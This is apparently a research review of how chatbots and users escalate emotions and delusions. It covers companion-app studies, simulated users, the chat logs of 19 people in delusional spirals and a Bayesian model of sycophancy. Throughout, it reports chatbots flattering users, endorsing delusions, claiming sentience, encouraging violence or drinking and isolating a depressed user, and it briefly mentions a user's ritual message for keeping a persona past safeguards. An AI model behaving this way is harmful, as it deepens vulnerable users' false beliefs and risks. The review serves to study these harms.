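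Short excerpts hide slow growth. If a user's anger rose by 2 per cent per exchange, nobody could see the change in two or three exchanges, but the anger would double in 35. Excerpts also make it hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot started it, because a screenshot begins wherever the user cropped it. Chu and colleagues infer that users usually set the tone, because users were first to cross the 0.5 mark for seven of the eight emotions. Their counts for messages after the opening one fit this inference poorly. At the second message, the chatbot was first to cross for anger in 1,470 conversations and the user in 1,093.

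This evidence all comes from companion apps that are about three years old or more, which many people used for role-play. We can infer little from it about how a current general-purpose assistant responds to someone upset about work.

### Replika with simulated users

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with simulated users. They instructed a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play nine people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder, or the misogynistic outlook of the "incel" community. Each simulated user had a paid account in girlfriend or boyfriend mode and spent 40 exchanges getting acquainted with Replika before starting scenarios of up to 15 turns on risky subjects. They collected 1,674 exchanges across 25 scenarios.

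A classifier trained on the same labelled Reddit comments rated 39.8 per cent of Replika's replies as mainly curious and 20.7 per cent as mainly caring. Anger, annoyance, disgust and nervousness each came to less than 1 per cent. Replika's emotional range was much narrower than the simulated users', so it rarely mirrored negative emotions.

Juneja and Lomidze put 90.9 per cent of replies in a category called "supportive reinforcement and mirroring", but this isn't a rate of emotional mirroring, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the previous result. The category covers replies that affirm or echo what the user said, whatever emotion they express, and it combines validating a feeling with validating a belief or a plan.

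Of Replika's replies, 15.2 per cent were judged harmful. The share was 71.8 per cent when a simulated user announced a risky intention and Replika answered supportively. One simulated user drank every night to manage flashbacks, and Replika replied, "I'll support you and help you keep this going." The reply is kind and fairly calm, but it is harmful because it endorses the drinking, and a search for heated replies would miss it. The pattern held on Character.ai, where 46.9 per cent of replies were emotionally neutral and 35.7 per cent were harmful.

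GPT-5 assigned these labels, and its labels matched a human check on 86.8 per cent of 250 exchanges. If about 15 per cent of replies are harmful, labelling every reply harmless would be right about 85 per cent of the time, so the harm rates are rough. They also come from scenarios that Juneja and Lomidze designed to be dangerous, so they aren't rates for ordinary users. The study has no comparison with users who talked to someone else or to nobody, so it can't show whether Replika made anyone's state worse.

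### Delusion-related language over 34 turns

Measuring whether chatbots amplify feelings over many turns requires longer conversations. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), a University of Illinois study, simulated 3,500 conversations of 34 turns each. Each simulated user was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, given five posts by a real Reddit user and told to reply in the same style. One group of simulated users was based on 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about paranoia, hallucinations or feelings of unreality. The comparison group was based on people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering, matched as far as possible on how much they wrote and the kind of language they used. The simulated users then talked to GPT-5 or to one of two small open models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B.

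Shimgekar and colleagues scored messages with a "DelusionScore" between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a message is to be delusion-related based on its resemblance to posts from the first set of forums. With GPT-5, the score rose by 0.021 per turn in the first group and fell by 0.013 per turn in the comparison group. The other two models gave nearly the same results, and the pattern held in conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

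The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact slopes. The first group's average score with GPT-5 was 0.75, and a steady rise of 0.021 per turn around that average would take the score from 0.40 to 1.10, above its maximum of 1. The score must therefore have climbed quickly and then levelled off. The slopes for the eleven separate themes, such as surveillance or grandiosity, are also all smaller than the overall slope for GPT-5, which is odd if the themes divide up the same conversations.

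Comparing the two groups can't establish whether the chatbot causes the rise, because the groups talk about different things. GPT-5-nano, told to imitate someone who posts about unreality, might play the part more strongly as the conversation continues with any partner, since its own earlier messages are in its context. A useful control would have been the same simulated users talking to a partner that only asked neutral questions.

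The mitigation that Shimgekar and colleagues tested comes closer to answering this question. Before each reply, they added the DelusionScore of the user's last message to the chatbot's prompt and told the chatbot to respond accordingly. The score then fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn with all three models. Because the simulated users were the same, the difference must come from the replies.

In one example, the user believes that a website's moderators are secretly discussing and targeting them. The ordinary reply helps to build this belief by calling it alarming and asking whether the user has noticed other patterns that suggest surveillance. The reply with the score validates the user's feeling by acknowledging the worry, but says that it can't confirm what the moderators intend and offers to explain how moderation usually works.

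This is the best evidence in the section that replies can push conviction-like language up or down over many turns, but the study doesn't measure emotion or belief. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends partly on topic. If the chatbot steers the conversation towards moderation policy, the score drops whether or not the user has changed their mind. A language model playing a frightened person is also probably easier to steer than a real frightened person.

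### How people feel after talking to a chatbot

The most detailed study of real people's feelings in chatbot conversations is *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), by Heffner, Qin and colleagues at Yale, Google DeepMind and other institutions. In the winter of 2023–24, 334 people had three conversations of about five minutes each with GPT-4, on topics ranging from gratitude to depression. Another 193 people wrote about the same topics in a journal for a minute each. Everyone rated their happiness after each topic, and GPT-4 rated the sentiment of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive).

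GPT-4's sentiment rose by 0.59 points for each one-point rise in the user's, with an intercept of 3.9. Taken at face value, this means a user at 2 got replies averaging about 5, and a user at 8 got replies averaging about 8.6. The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90 per cent of cases, but it still seems to have tracked users' moods more closely than the companion apps in Chu and colleagues' screenshots did, though sentiment there was measured on a different scale. As the chat went on, users' own messages became more positive on negative topics and slightly less positive on positive ones.

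Heffner and colleagues also estimated how much each party's sentiment depended on the previous exchange. For the user's sentiment, the coefficients were 0.35 for the chatbot's last message and 0.21 for the user's own last message. For the chatbot's sentiment, they were 0.35 for the user's last message and 0.18 for the chatbot's own.

Given these four numbers, a bad mood would fade over successive exchanges. Suppose both parties start one point below where they would otherwise be. After one exchange the user is 0.56 points below (0.35 plus 0.21), and after three exchanges only about 0.17. For a bad mood to grow, each party's influence on the other would have to be about 0.8, more than twice what Heffner and colleagues measured. The chatbot's relative influence on users was greater on negative topics, which is good when the chatbot is upbeat but would be dangerous if it weren't.

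This result is an average over short chats with one prompted model, so the feedback loop could have been much stronger for a few users. A single sentiment scale also can't distinguish fury from grief, since both score low.

People were happier after chatting than after journaling for nine of twelve topics, with the largest gaps on the most negative ones. Heffner and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot and note that the two groups' opening texts were similar in length and tone. But the journalers rated their happiness about a minute after they started writing about a painful memory, while the chatbot users did so after four to six minutes, so some of the gap may reflect the feeling fading with time.

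*AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested venting more directly. In the study, 150 people described a frustrating experience with another person, once to a chatbot and once in a journal, a week apart and in varying order. The chatbot was Snapchat's My AI and the chat lasted ten minutes, according to SMU, the researchers' university in Singapore. Anger, frustration and fear were lower after the chatbot than after the journal, but sadness, stress and the sense of social support didn't differ. Because each person did both, differences between people can't explain the result, so the comparison is stronger than the one in Heffner and colleagues' experiment.

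In a later experiment, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026, *Emotional support through AI*) tested whether it matters who people think is listening. They told some of the 279 participants that they were venting to an AI and led the rest to believe they were venting to a person. A chatbot wrote the replies for both groups, with light editing for the second. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. Because both groups received replies, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the replies and how much from venting itself.

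That second explanation is plausible. In *Generative Confidants*, a 2026 diary study of people who use AI for emotional support, most participants (22) described difficult feelings giving way to better ones during or after a chat. One said that typing it all out helped in itself.

These experiments show that people usually feel somewhat better after venting to a chatbot. None of them varied how the chatbot replied, so they can't show whether a mirroring reply works better or worse than a calm one. A ten-minute chat about an ordinary quarrel is also a poor test of mutual escalation.

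### Anger, fear, sadness and elation

These studies cover anger better than any other emotion. In the companion screenshots, chatbots' replies weakly tracked users' anger, and a short chat lowered anger more than journaling did. But none of the studies includes a message-by-message record of one user's anger across a long conversation. There is also little evidence about plans users make in anger. Juneja and Lomidze found that 31.2 per cent of Replika's replies were harmful when the incel character described violent fantasies, though Replika rarely sounded angry.

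Chatbots handled ordinary anxiety better than suspicion. Venting to My AI reduced fear, and Replika gave no harmful replies in the four anxiety scenarios, one of which involved catastrophising. In the Illinois simulations, however, language about surveillance and being targeted increased with all three models. This doesn't show that fear increased too, because none of these studies measured both fear and talk of persecution. A simple way to check would be to build on *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), in which 150 people recalled one upsetting issue for anger and another for fear, and rated six emotions separately before each chat. Repeating those ratings after every few replies would show whether fear rises along with suspicion.

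Chatbots in the Reddit screenshots expressed more sadness than users did on average, and Chu and colleagues report the same for pessimism. This is the closest that dataset comes to showing a negative feeling amplified, though it may only be sympathy, since a reply expressing sorrow at bad news would score as sad. Sadness also responded less to venting than anger did. Pessimism is the nearest category to despair, but Chu and colleagues give no slope for it, so their results don't show whether replies followed a user's hopelessness. The best evidence on despair comes from Replika's replies to the depressed characters. It did worst when they were withdrawing from other people. It told one of them, "You don't need anyone else," and 46.9 per cent of its replies to them were harmful.

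Chatbots followed joy more closely than any other emotion, and they were already more joyful than users. If mutual escalation happens in ordinary use, it is most likely to involve elation. Yet users in Heffner and colleagues' study became slightly less positive while discussing happy topics, perhaps because they were so positive at the start. We can't infer much about mania or grandiosity from either result. Grandiose language increased in the Illinois simulations, but Allan Brooks was both thrilled and frightened by his discovery, and a score for joy would have missed his fear.

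## Who drives the spiral, the user or the chatbot?

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere obtained the chat logs of 19 people who became delusional while using chatbots. After the chatbot endorsed a delusion, the user's next message was more likely to endorse one too, even after accounting for what the user had already said. The chatbot's earlier messages predicted its own later messages even more strongly. This is the best evidence so far of mutual escalation in real spirals, but it doesn't show that a different chatbot would have left these people better off.

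### Two accounts of the same conversation

Suppose a man spends a month telling a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him. The chatbot agrees at increasing length, and by the end he has covered his windows and stopped going to work. A reader couldn't tell from the log whether the chatbot had made him worse.

Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop of validation and growing confidence, which they call bidirectional belief amplification, that depends on both the user and the chatbot. The chatbot contributes sycophancy, a confident tone whether or not it is right, and a readiness to take on whatever character the conversation suggests. The user contributes confirmation bias (giving extra weight to whatever fits an existing belief) and a tendency to treat the chatbot as a person. Users who dislike the chatbot's attitude can also give it new instructions or start again, so its objections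 may not last long.

In a preprint, Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be strongest in people who are already unwell, though they describe much of their proposal as speculative. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also more often isolated, which leaves them more time for the chatbot and fewer people to contradict it. Two members of the team are clinicians who have seen similar patterns in British patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Three work for Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, according to the preprint, so they have no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the chatbot's part.

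The rival account is that the man was becoming ill anyway, and the chatbot was just the technology he happened to be using. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. In 1919 Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that invisible wires connected their beds to an "influencing machine". Radio and television later shaped what patients believed without necessarily making them ill. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tests this position, which holds that the chatbot has little or no effect and that the user's delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever it replied.

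The view that the user drives the spiral is more plausible than the transcripts make it look. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a chatbot that argued might have done no better than one that agreed. Heavy use can also be a symptom, since someone who is sleepless and elated may write for hours to anything that answers. The argument's weak point is its comparison of chatbots with television because, judging by Ms. A's logs, ChatGPT helped to form her delusion.

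Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, said in Stanford HAI's *AI's ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) that a chatbot's warmth and its dismissal of counterevidence can destabilise "a user who is primed for delusion". If so, some spirals may require both the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour, and changing either could prevent them.

All three accounts predict a log full of agreement. They differ on what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently, which no log records. But logs can be used to test one prediction of the mutual account, that the user's next message is easier to predict from both sides' earlier messages than from the user's alone.

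### Two copies of GPT-4o-mini

Dohnány and colleagues looked for this pattern in simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One played an employee and the other played the chatbot. Every conversation ran for 10 turns and opened with the employee saying that the team hadn't invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The researchers varied how paranoid the employee was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from inquisitive to actively reinforcing paranoia. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 300 conversations, and another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

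The more paranoid one party's message was, the more paranoid the other's next message tended to be. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user, after allowing for the pairing, the point in the conversation and the speaker's own earlier paranoia. These coefficients show that paranoia carried over between the two, but whether it also grew depends on how much of each party's own paranoia persisted from message to message.

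The simulation reveals little about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. As in the University of Illinois simulations, the "user" was a language model, which can't lose sleep or ask a friend for a second opinion. The simulation is more informative about the chatbot, but part of that result came from the researchers' instructions. They assigned the chatbot its characters to imitate habits it might pick up over a much longer conversation, and whether chatbots do pick up such habits is part of the dispute. The simulation does show that GPT-4o-mini's replies become more paranoid when the user's messages do, and that two parties who both behave this way can form a loop.

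### The logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 4,761 real conversations. Some of the 19 participants answered a survey, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Where the model is known, GPT-4o accounts for 81 per cent and GPT-5 for 12 per cent. The median conversation has 14 messages and the longest has 5,067. Two participants supplied nearly half of all messages.

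The team's summaries of the logs show both users and chatbots leading the way. One user asked the chatbot to disregard reality. Another asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. But a third user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. A fourth cited articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the chatbot's claims about sentience. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others had worked hard to suppress.

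Some spirals began as fiction. One user who was writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a recurring character and developed romantic feelings for it. It is hard to say who led in a case like this, because the user asked for the story and the chatbot kept telling it.

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who say they went through such spirals. Moore and colleagues, who took part in that work, say the interviews included many of the same participants and corroborated their logs.

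To count what happened across all the logs, Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes, such as the user expressing romantic interest or the chatbot claiming to be sentient. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to check every message for each code. Gemini seems to apply the codes too often. When the team compared it with three human readers on 280 random messages, checking one code on each, Gemini found the code in 49 messages and the majority of the readers found it in 25. The study's percentages are therefore rough, and some are probably too high.

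### Flattery, romance and long conversations

In their summary of the published version, presented at the FAccT conference, Moore and colleagues report that chatbots displayed sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of their messages. (The preprint gives the figure as more than 80 per cent in its introduction and more than 70 per cent under a chart.) "Sycophancy" here covers six codes. One of the most common, at 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages, is a reflective summary, which restates what the user said. A therapist does the same thing when they say "it sounds as though you felt watched", and restating a belief doesn't have to mean agreeing with it. The sycophancy figure is therefore not the rate at which chatbots agreed with delusions.

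More worryingly, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of messages. One reply called a user's idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often rephrased and extended what the user had said, then said it had grand implications. Such replies amplify the idea by going further than the user did. In the companion-app screenshots from 2022 and 2023, by contrast, chatbots usually answered anger with a weaker version of it.

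Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, according to the summary, although one passage of the preprint says all 19 did. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim or imply it was sentient were 3.9 times the baseline. The baseline covers every conversation in the logs, including those about careers and inventions, so part of the difference must arise because romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations, whoever started them.

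Romantic messages from either party also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient predicted that the rest would be more than 50 per cent longer. Moore and colleagues predicted how many messages would follow each message, controlling for the fraction of the conversation already completed. But halfway through any conversation, the number of messages still to come is half the total. The regression therefore shows that romantic messages occur in longer conversations. It can't show whether romance keeps people talking or long conversations become romantic. Moore and colleagues allow for both possibilities in the preprint's abstract, but in the conclusion they write that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, which their analysis doesn't establish.

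### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which a user expressed violent thoughts about others. The summary of the published version gives these rates for the chatbots' responses:

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
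|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged or validated the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

(The preprint's text gives 17 per cent for encouraging violence, but its own chart gives 33.3 per cent. The lower figure may be a confusion with the 16.7 per cent for discouraging it.)

Chatbots acknowledged feelings at similar rates in both situations but treated the user's plan differently. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and said he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first and then, if he still wanted revenge, taking it with her beside him as "retribution incarnate". This might have delayed an attack, but it validated the belief that revenge was right.

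The gap may exist because chatbots can refer suicidal users to a crisis line but have no standard response to users who want revenge. The numbers are small, though, and Gemini labelled the replies. The analysis also starts from messages in which users had already voiced suicidal or violent thoughts, so it can show that chatbots encouraged violence but not how often they raised it first.

### Four pathways of influence

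Mehta and colleagues tried to measure how much users and chatbots influenced each other. Their team overlaps with Moore's and they used almost the same messages, so the two studies aren't independent. Their model uses only a yes-or-no label for whether each message endorses a delusion, meaning an impossible or highly implausible idea that the writer appears to believe. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages and users in 15.3 per cent of theirs. The gap doesn't show that chatbots led, since a long reply has more room for a delusional sentence than a short question does.

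The model has four pathways. A user's endorsement can affect the chatbot's later messages, which Mehta and colleagues call belief mirroring, and a chatbot's endorsement can affect the user's, which they call belief reinforcement. Each party's endorsements can also affect that same party's later messages. Every pathway has a strength and a decay rate, and the effect of one endorsement after *n* turns is:

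effect = strength × e^(−decay × *n*)

The effect is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a message endorses a delusion. Adding about 0.7 to the log-odds doubles the odds. The effects of successive endorsements add up, starting from a separate baseline for each person and each person's chatbot.

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot merely echoes the user by removing the pathway from chatbot to user and fitting the model again. They compared the two versions with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable the data are under the fuller model. The statistic was 2,988. The test has 3 degrees of freedom because removing the pathway removes three parameters (its average strength, its variation between people and its decay rate). If the pathway had no effect, the statistic would usually be around 3 and would exceed 16 only about once in a thousand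 times.

Chance can't plausibly explain a result of 2,988, but that number doesn't measure the size of the effect. With 180,921 user messages, even a weak dependence produces a huge statistic. The fuller model gives each observed label about 0.8 per cent more probability on average.

### How large the influences are

The estimated strength of influence is 5.68 from user to chatbot and 1.25 from chatbot to user. These figures overstate both the effects and the gap between them, because the model applies one round of decay before a message has any effect. The decay rate is 1.51 from user to chatbot, so the effect on the chatbot's next reply is 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or 1.25. From chatbot to user, the decay rate is 0.86, so the effect on the user's next message is 1.25 × e^(−0.86), or 0.53.

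The table applies the same arithmetic to all four pathways. A chatbot's influence on itself has a strength of 1.25 and a decay rate of 0.27, and a user's influence on themselves has a strength of 1.01 and a decay rate of 0.29. The last column gives the average influence that Mehta and colleagues found in the logs, where many endorsements overlap.

| Pathway | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns | Sum over all later turns | Average in the logs |
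|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

When a user endorses a delusion, the odds that the chatbot's next reply endorses one rise by a factor of about 3.5. When the chatbot endorses one, the odds that the user's next message does so rise by a factor of about 1.7. Mehta and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer, and by the third turn it is the larger of the two. But both effects are small by then, and the chatbot's raises the odds by only about a tenth.

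In the column of sums, a single endorsement of a delusion by a user has a larger total effect on the chatbot (1.6) than one by the chatbot has on the user (0.9). The column of averages shows the reverse, mainly because chatbots endorsed delusions much more often than users did. On average, the chatbot influenced the user's messages about as much as the user did, which fits the mutual account.

### Why the chatbot's influence on itself dominates

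Compared with the other pathways, a chatbot's influence on its own later messages fades slowly and is renewed often. It takes about 2.5 turns to halve, while the user's influence on the chatbot takes about half a turn. Chatbots endorsed delusions so often that a new endorsement frequently arrived before the effect of the last one had faded. Multiplying the sum of 4.0 by the 28.6 per cent of chatbot messages that endorse a delusion gives about 1.1, close to the average that Mehta and colleagues report.

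With the model's average values, a chatbot reply has about a 7 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion if neither party has endorsed one before. The chance for the next reply rises to about 28 per cent if the user has endorsed delusions in five messages in a row and the chatbot in none, and to about 60 per cent if the chatbot has endorsed them in its last five replies and the user in none.

The chatbot's effect on the user is smaller. A user with average values starts with about a 5 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion in a given message. Five endorsements in a row by the chatbot raise that chance to about 11 per cent.

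Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot sustains delusions more by staying consistent with its earlier messages than by responding to the user, although public discussion mostly blames sycophancy. They compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after a push from the user. This makes sense because the chatbot's earlier replies are part of the context for its next one. If they are right, a chatbot needs to be able to recover after a bad reply as well as avoid giving one, and researchers have begun to test recovery separately.

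Sycophancy and consistency are hard to separate, however. A chatbot may endorse a delusion to please the user and then repeat it to stay consistent, but in the model, only the first endorsement counts as a response to the user. Sycophancy could therefore start most runs of endorsements but explain little of how long they last.

### Prediction is not proof of cause

Mehta and colleagues used one of a family of tests that goes back to the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond those based on the other's past alone. Causes come before their effects, so a real influence should usually pass this test. But Mehta and colleagues note that many things that aren't causes pass it too.

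The most serious problem is that the user's messages and the chatbot's replies may have a common cause. If someone sleeps less each night and becomes more manic, both may become stranger, and each will predict the other. The test counts against the idea that a chatbot only echoes its user, but it doesn't rule out the more serious alternative that an illness was driving the whole conversation.

The topic of a conversation can have the same effect. The model gives each participant one baseline for all their user messages and another for all their chatbot messages, not separate baselines for each conversation. Suppose someone asks for recipes in one conversation and discusses cosmic awakening in the next. The chatbot's messages about awakening will resemble each other because they share a subject, and the model will count this as the chatbot influencing itself. A ritual message that the user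 pastes in at the start would do the same. Some of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself is therefore probably due to the subject of the conversation.

Errors in the labels could also make the chatbot appear to lead when it is following the user. Suppose a user who already believes that a car is following him writes, "I keep seeing the same grey car." The annotating model sees no explicit claim and marks the message as not delusional. The chatbot replies that he is right to suspect surveillance, and he answers, "I knew it." According to the labels, the chatbot endorsed the delusion first and the user followed, although he already held the belief. This can happen because the chatbot's reply may reflect signs of the belief that the label on the user's message missed.

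Such errors are common enough to matter. Compared with the majority judgment of three human readers, the annotating model missed about a fifth of the user messages that endorsed a delusion, and about a third of the messages it flagged were false alarms. The model also labeled each message using the three preceding messages as context. A message like "I knew it" can't be interpreted without that context, but including it means that a delusional reply from the chatbot can affect the label on the user's next message.

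The sample also favours finding that the chatbot had an influence, because many people entered it through the Human Line Project. Someone whose delusions grew without much help from a chatbot, and who never blamed one, would be less likely to join that project. The logs also leave out people who received the same flattery and weren't affected by it, so the study can't show how much depends on the user's vulnerability.

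The model estimates how much the 19 participants differed from each other. Mehta and colleagues were surprised that the chatbot's influence on users varied much less between participants than users' influence on the chatbot did (standard deviations of 0.62 and 2.39), but they advise caution because the sample is small. Relative to the averages, the variation was also similar, since 0.62 is about half of the chatbot's average influence (1.25) and 2.39 is about two-fifths of the users' (5.68). The data are therefore not good evidence that people are all about equally susceptible to the chatbot's influence.

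An experiment could remove most of these doubts, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to study delusions. They are surely right about provoking delusions. Their objection is weaker against giving a random half of users a more careful chatbot, which companies could do whenever they introduce a safer version.

The Illinois simulations show that changing the chatbot's replies changes what happens next, but only with simulated users, whereas the logs come from real people but nobody varied the replies. It seems likely that chatbots helped to prolong and elaborate some of these delusions, because they supplied new material, dismissed counterevidence and endorsed delusions more often than the users did. The case that chatbots started any of the delusions is weaker, since the logs don't record what a person believed before the first message.

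Even a perfect causal estimate from these labels would only describe what people wrote, not what they believed or felt. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may turn a harmless odd belief into a clinical delusion by increasing preoccupation and conviction, which, along with distress, distinguish the two. How often someone mentions a belief is a fair guide to preoccupation but a poor one to conviction, and it doesn't measure distress. A man who writes twenty times that his neighbours are watching him might be more frightened by the end, or he might have grown used to the idea. Neither study scored the emotional intensity of the messages, so we can't yet tell from these logs whether fear or elation rose along with the delusions.

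## Can agreement alone mislead a careful user?

In principle, even a user who reasons perfectly can become almost certain of something false by talking to a chatbot that chooses its replies to agree with them, if they treat those replies as a fair sample of the evidence. Experiments with real people show a milder effect, in which agreement mostly keeps them from losing confidence they should lose. Agreement doesn't easily explain how someone comes to believe something they would have found absurd a month earlier, so some psychiatrists and philosophers look for other causes as well.

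### Ten incidents about Dana

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a user is 60 per cent confident that Dana, the colleague with the late sales figures, is trying to push them out. Over an evening, the chatbot helps the user recall ten incidents that fit, such as a meeting invitation that never came. Each incident is 1.5 times as likely if Dana is trying to push the user out as if she isn't.

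Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the user multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each incident. Confidence of 60 per cent means odds of 1.5 to 1, and after ten incidents the odds rise to about 86 to 1, or 99 per cent.

That answer is right only if the ten incidents are an unselected sample of Dana's behaviour. People who have worked together for years can nearly always find ten incidents that make a colleague look bad. If the chatbot would have come up with ten whether or not Dana was plotting, the incidents are not evidence either way, and the user should still be 60 per cent confident.

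Even a slight suspicion that the chatbot is selecting incidents should make a user much less confident. Suppose that an unselected incident looks bad with probability 0.6 if Dana is plotting and 0.4 if she isn't. Even if she is plotting, ten unselected incidents in a row would all look bad only 0.6 per cent of the time. A user who allows one chance in a hundred that the chatbot offers only incidents that fit the plot should therefore end up about 70 per cent confident that she is plotting, instead of the 99 per cent they would mistakenly reach by ignoring that possibility.

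### One round of the model

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turn this problem into a simulated conversation. Their example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, and the user starts at 50 per cent. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are safe says so 70 per cent of the time.
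2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts, like two headlines from the day's news. Each fact favours safety with probability 3/5, because vaccines are safe. If they were dangerous, the probability would be 2/5.
3. The chatbot chooses one thing to report. If it is being impartial, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever will most increase the user's belief in the opinion they have just stated, even if it has to make that up.
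4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy parameter, π, is the probability that the chatbot is sycophantic in any round. It is 0 for a chatbot that is always impartial and 1 for one that always tries to agree. The chatbot does not try to convince the user of any particular opinion, and it will support opposite opinions in successive rounds if the user changes their mind.

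With these settings, each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, as in the example about Dana. The user becomes 99 per cent certain that vaccines are dangerous once they have read 12 more replies supporting that view than opposing it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. The loop arises because a user who leans slightly the wrong way states the wrong opinion more often and so gets more support for it.

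The study used 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π. With an impartial chatbot, users very rarely became certain of the falsehood. The share who did was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and kept rising until it reached 50 per cent at π = 1, where the replies contain no information about vaccines. Half of the users then end up certain of each answer, depending mostly on which opinion they stated first.

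As a check, they also simulated a chatbot that makes up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer at every level of π above zero, so false information misleads more users when it is fitted to their opinions.

### A chatbot that states only truths

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues tested a "factual" sycophant, which reports one of two true facts, choosing the one that better suits the user. Users became certain of the falsehood less often than before, but still did so more often as π rose.

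The table gives the chance that a user who trusts the chatbot ever becomes 99 per cent certain of the falsehood. The figures are calculated from the model's settings and assume a conversation of unlimited length, so the simulated rates over 100 rounds should be the same or somewhat lower.

| Sycophancy (π) | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot states only truths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
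| 0.1 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Truthfulness helps a lot here, partly because the chatbot has only two facts to choose from. When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of them supports the claim 64 per cent of the time. With ten facts, the figure would be over 99 per cent, and the truthful chatbot would mislead users almost as often as the one that invents things. Real chatbots can draw on far more than ten facts about most subjects.

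### A user who knows about sycophancy

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues' informed user fully understands how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but doesn't know this chatbot's level of sycophancy, π. The user considers every value of π equally likely at first, then revises that estimate along with their belief about vaccines.

Informed users became certain of the falsehood much less often than trusting users did, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still did so significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. The rate fell when π was 0.6 or higher, because a chatbot that agrees nearly every time is easy to detect, as with the ten incidents in a row. Informing users and also restricting the chatbot to true facts didn't eliminate the problem. Informed users were more vulnerable to selected truths than to inventions, probably because selection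 is harder to detect.

Chandra and colleagues compare this with Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The comparison is a good one, but the remaining danger to their informed user is small. Someone who reasons correctly from correct assumptions is right at least 99 times in 100 when they are 99 per cent certain. So an informed user who starts at 50 per cent can become wrongly certain in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

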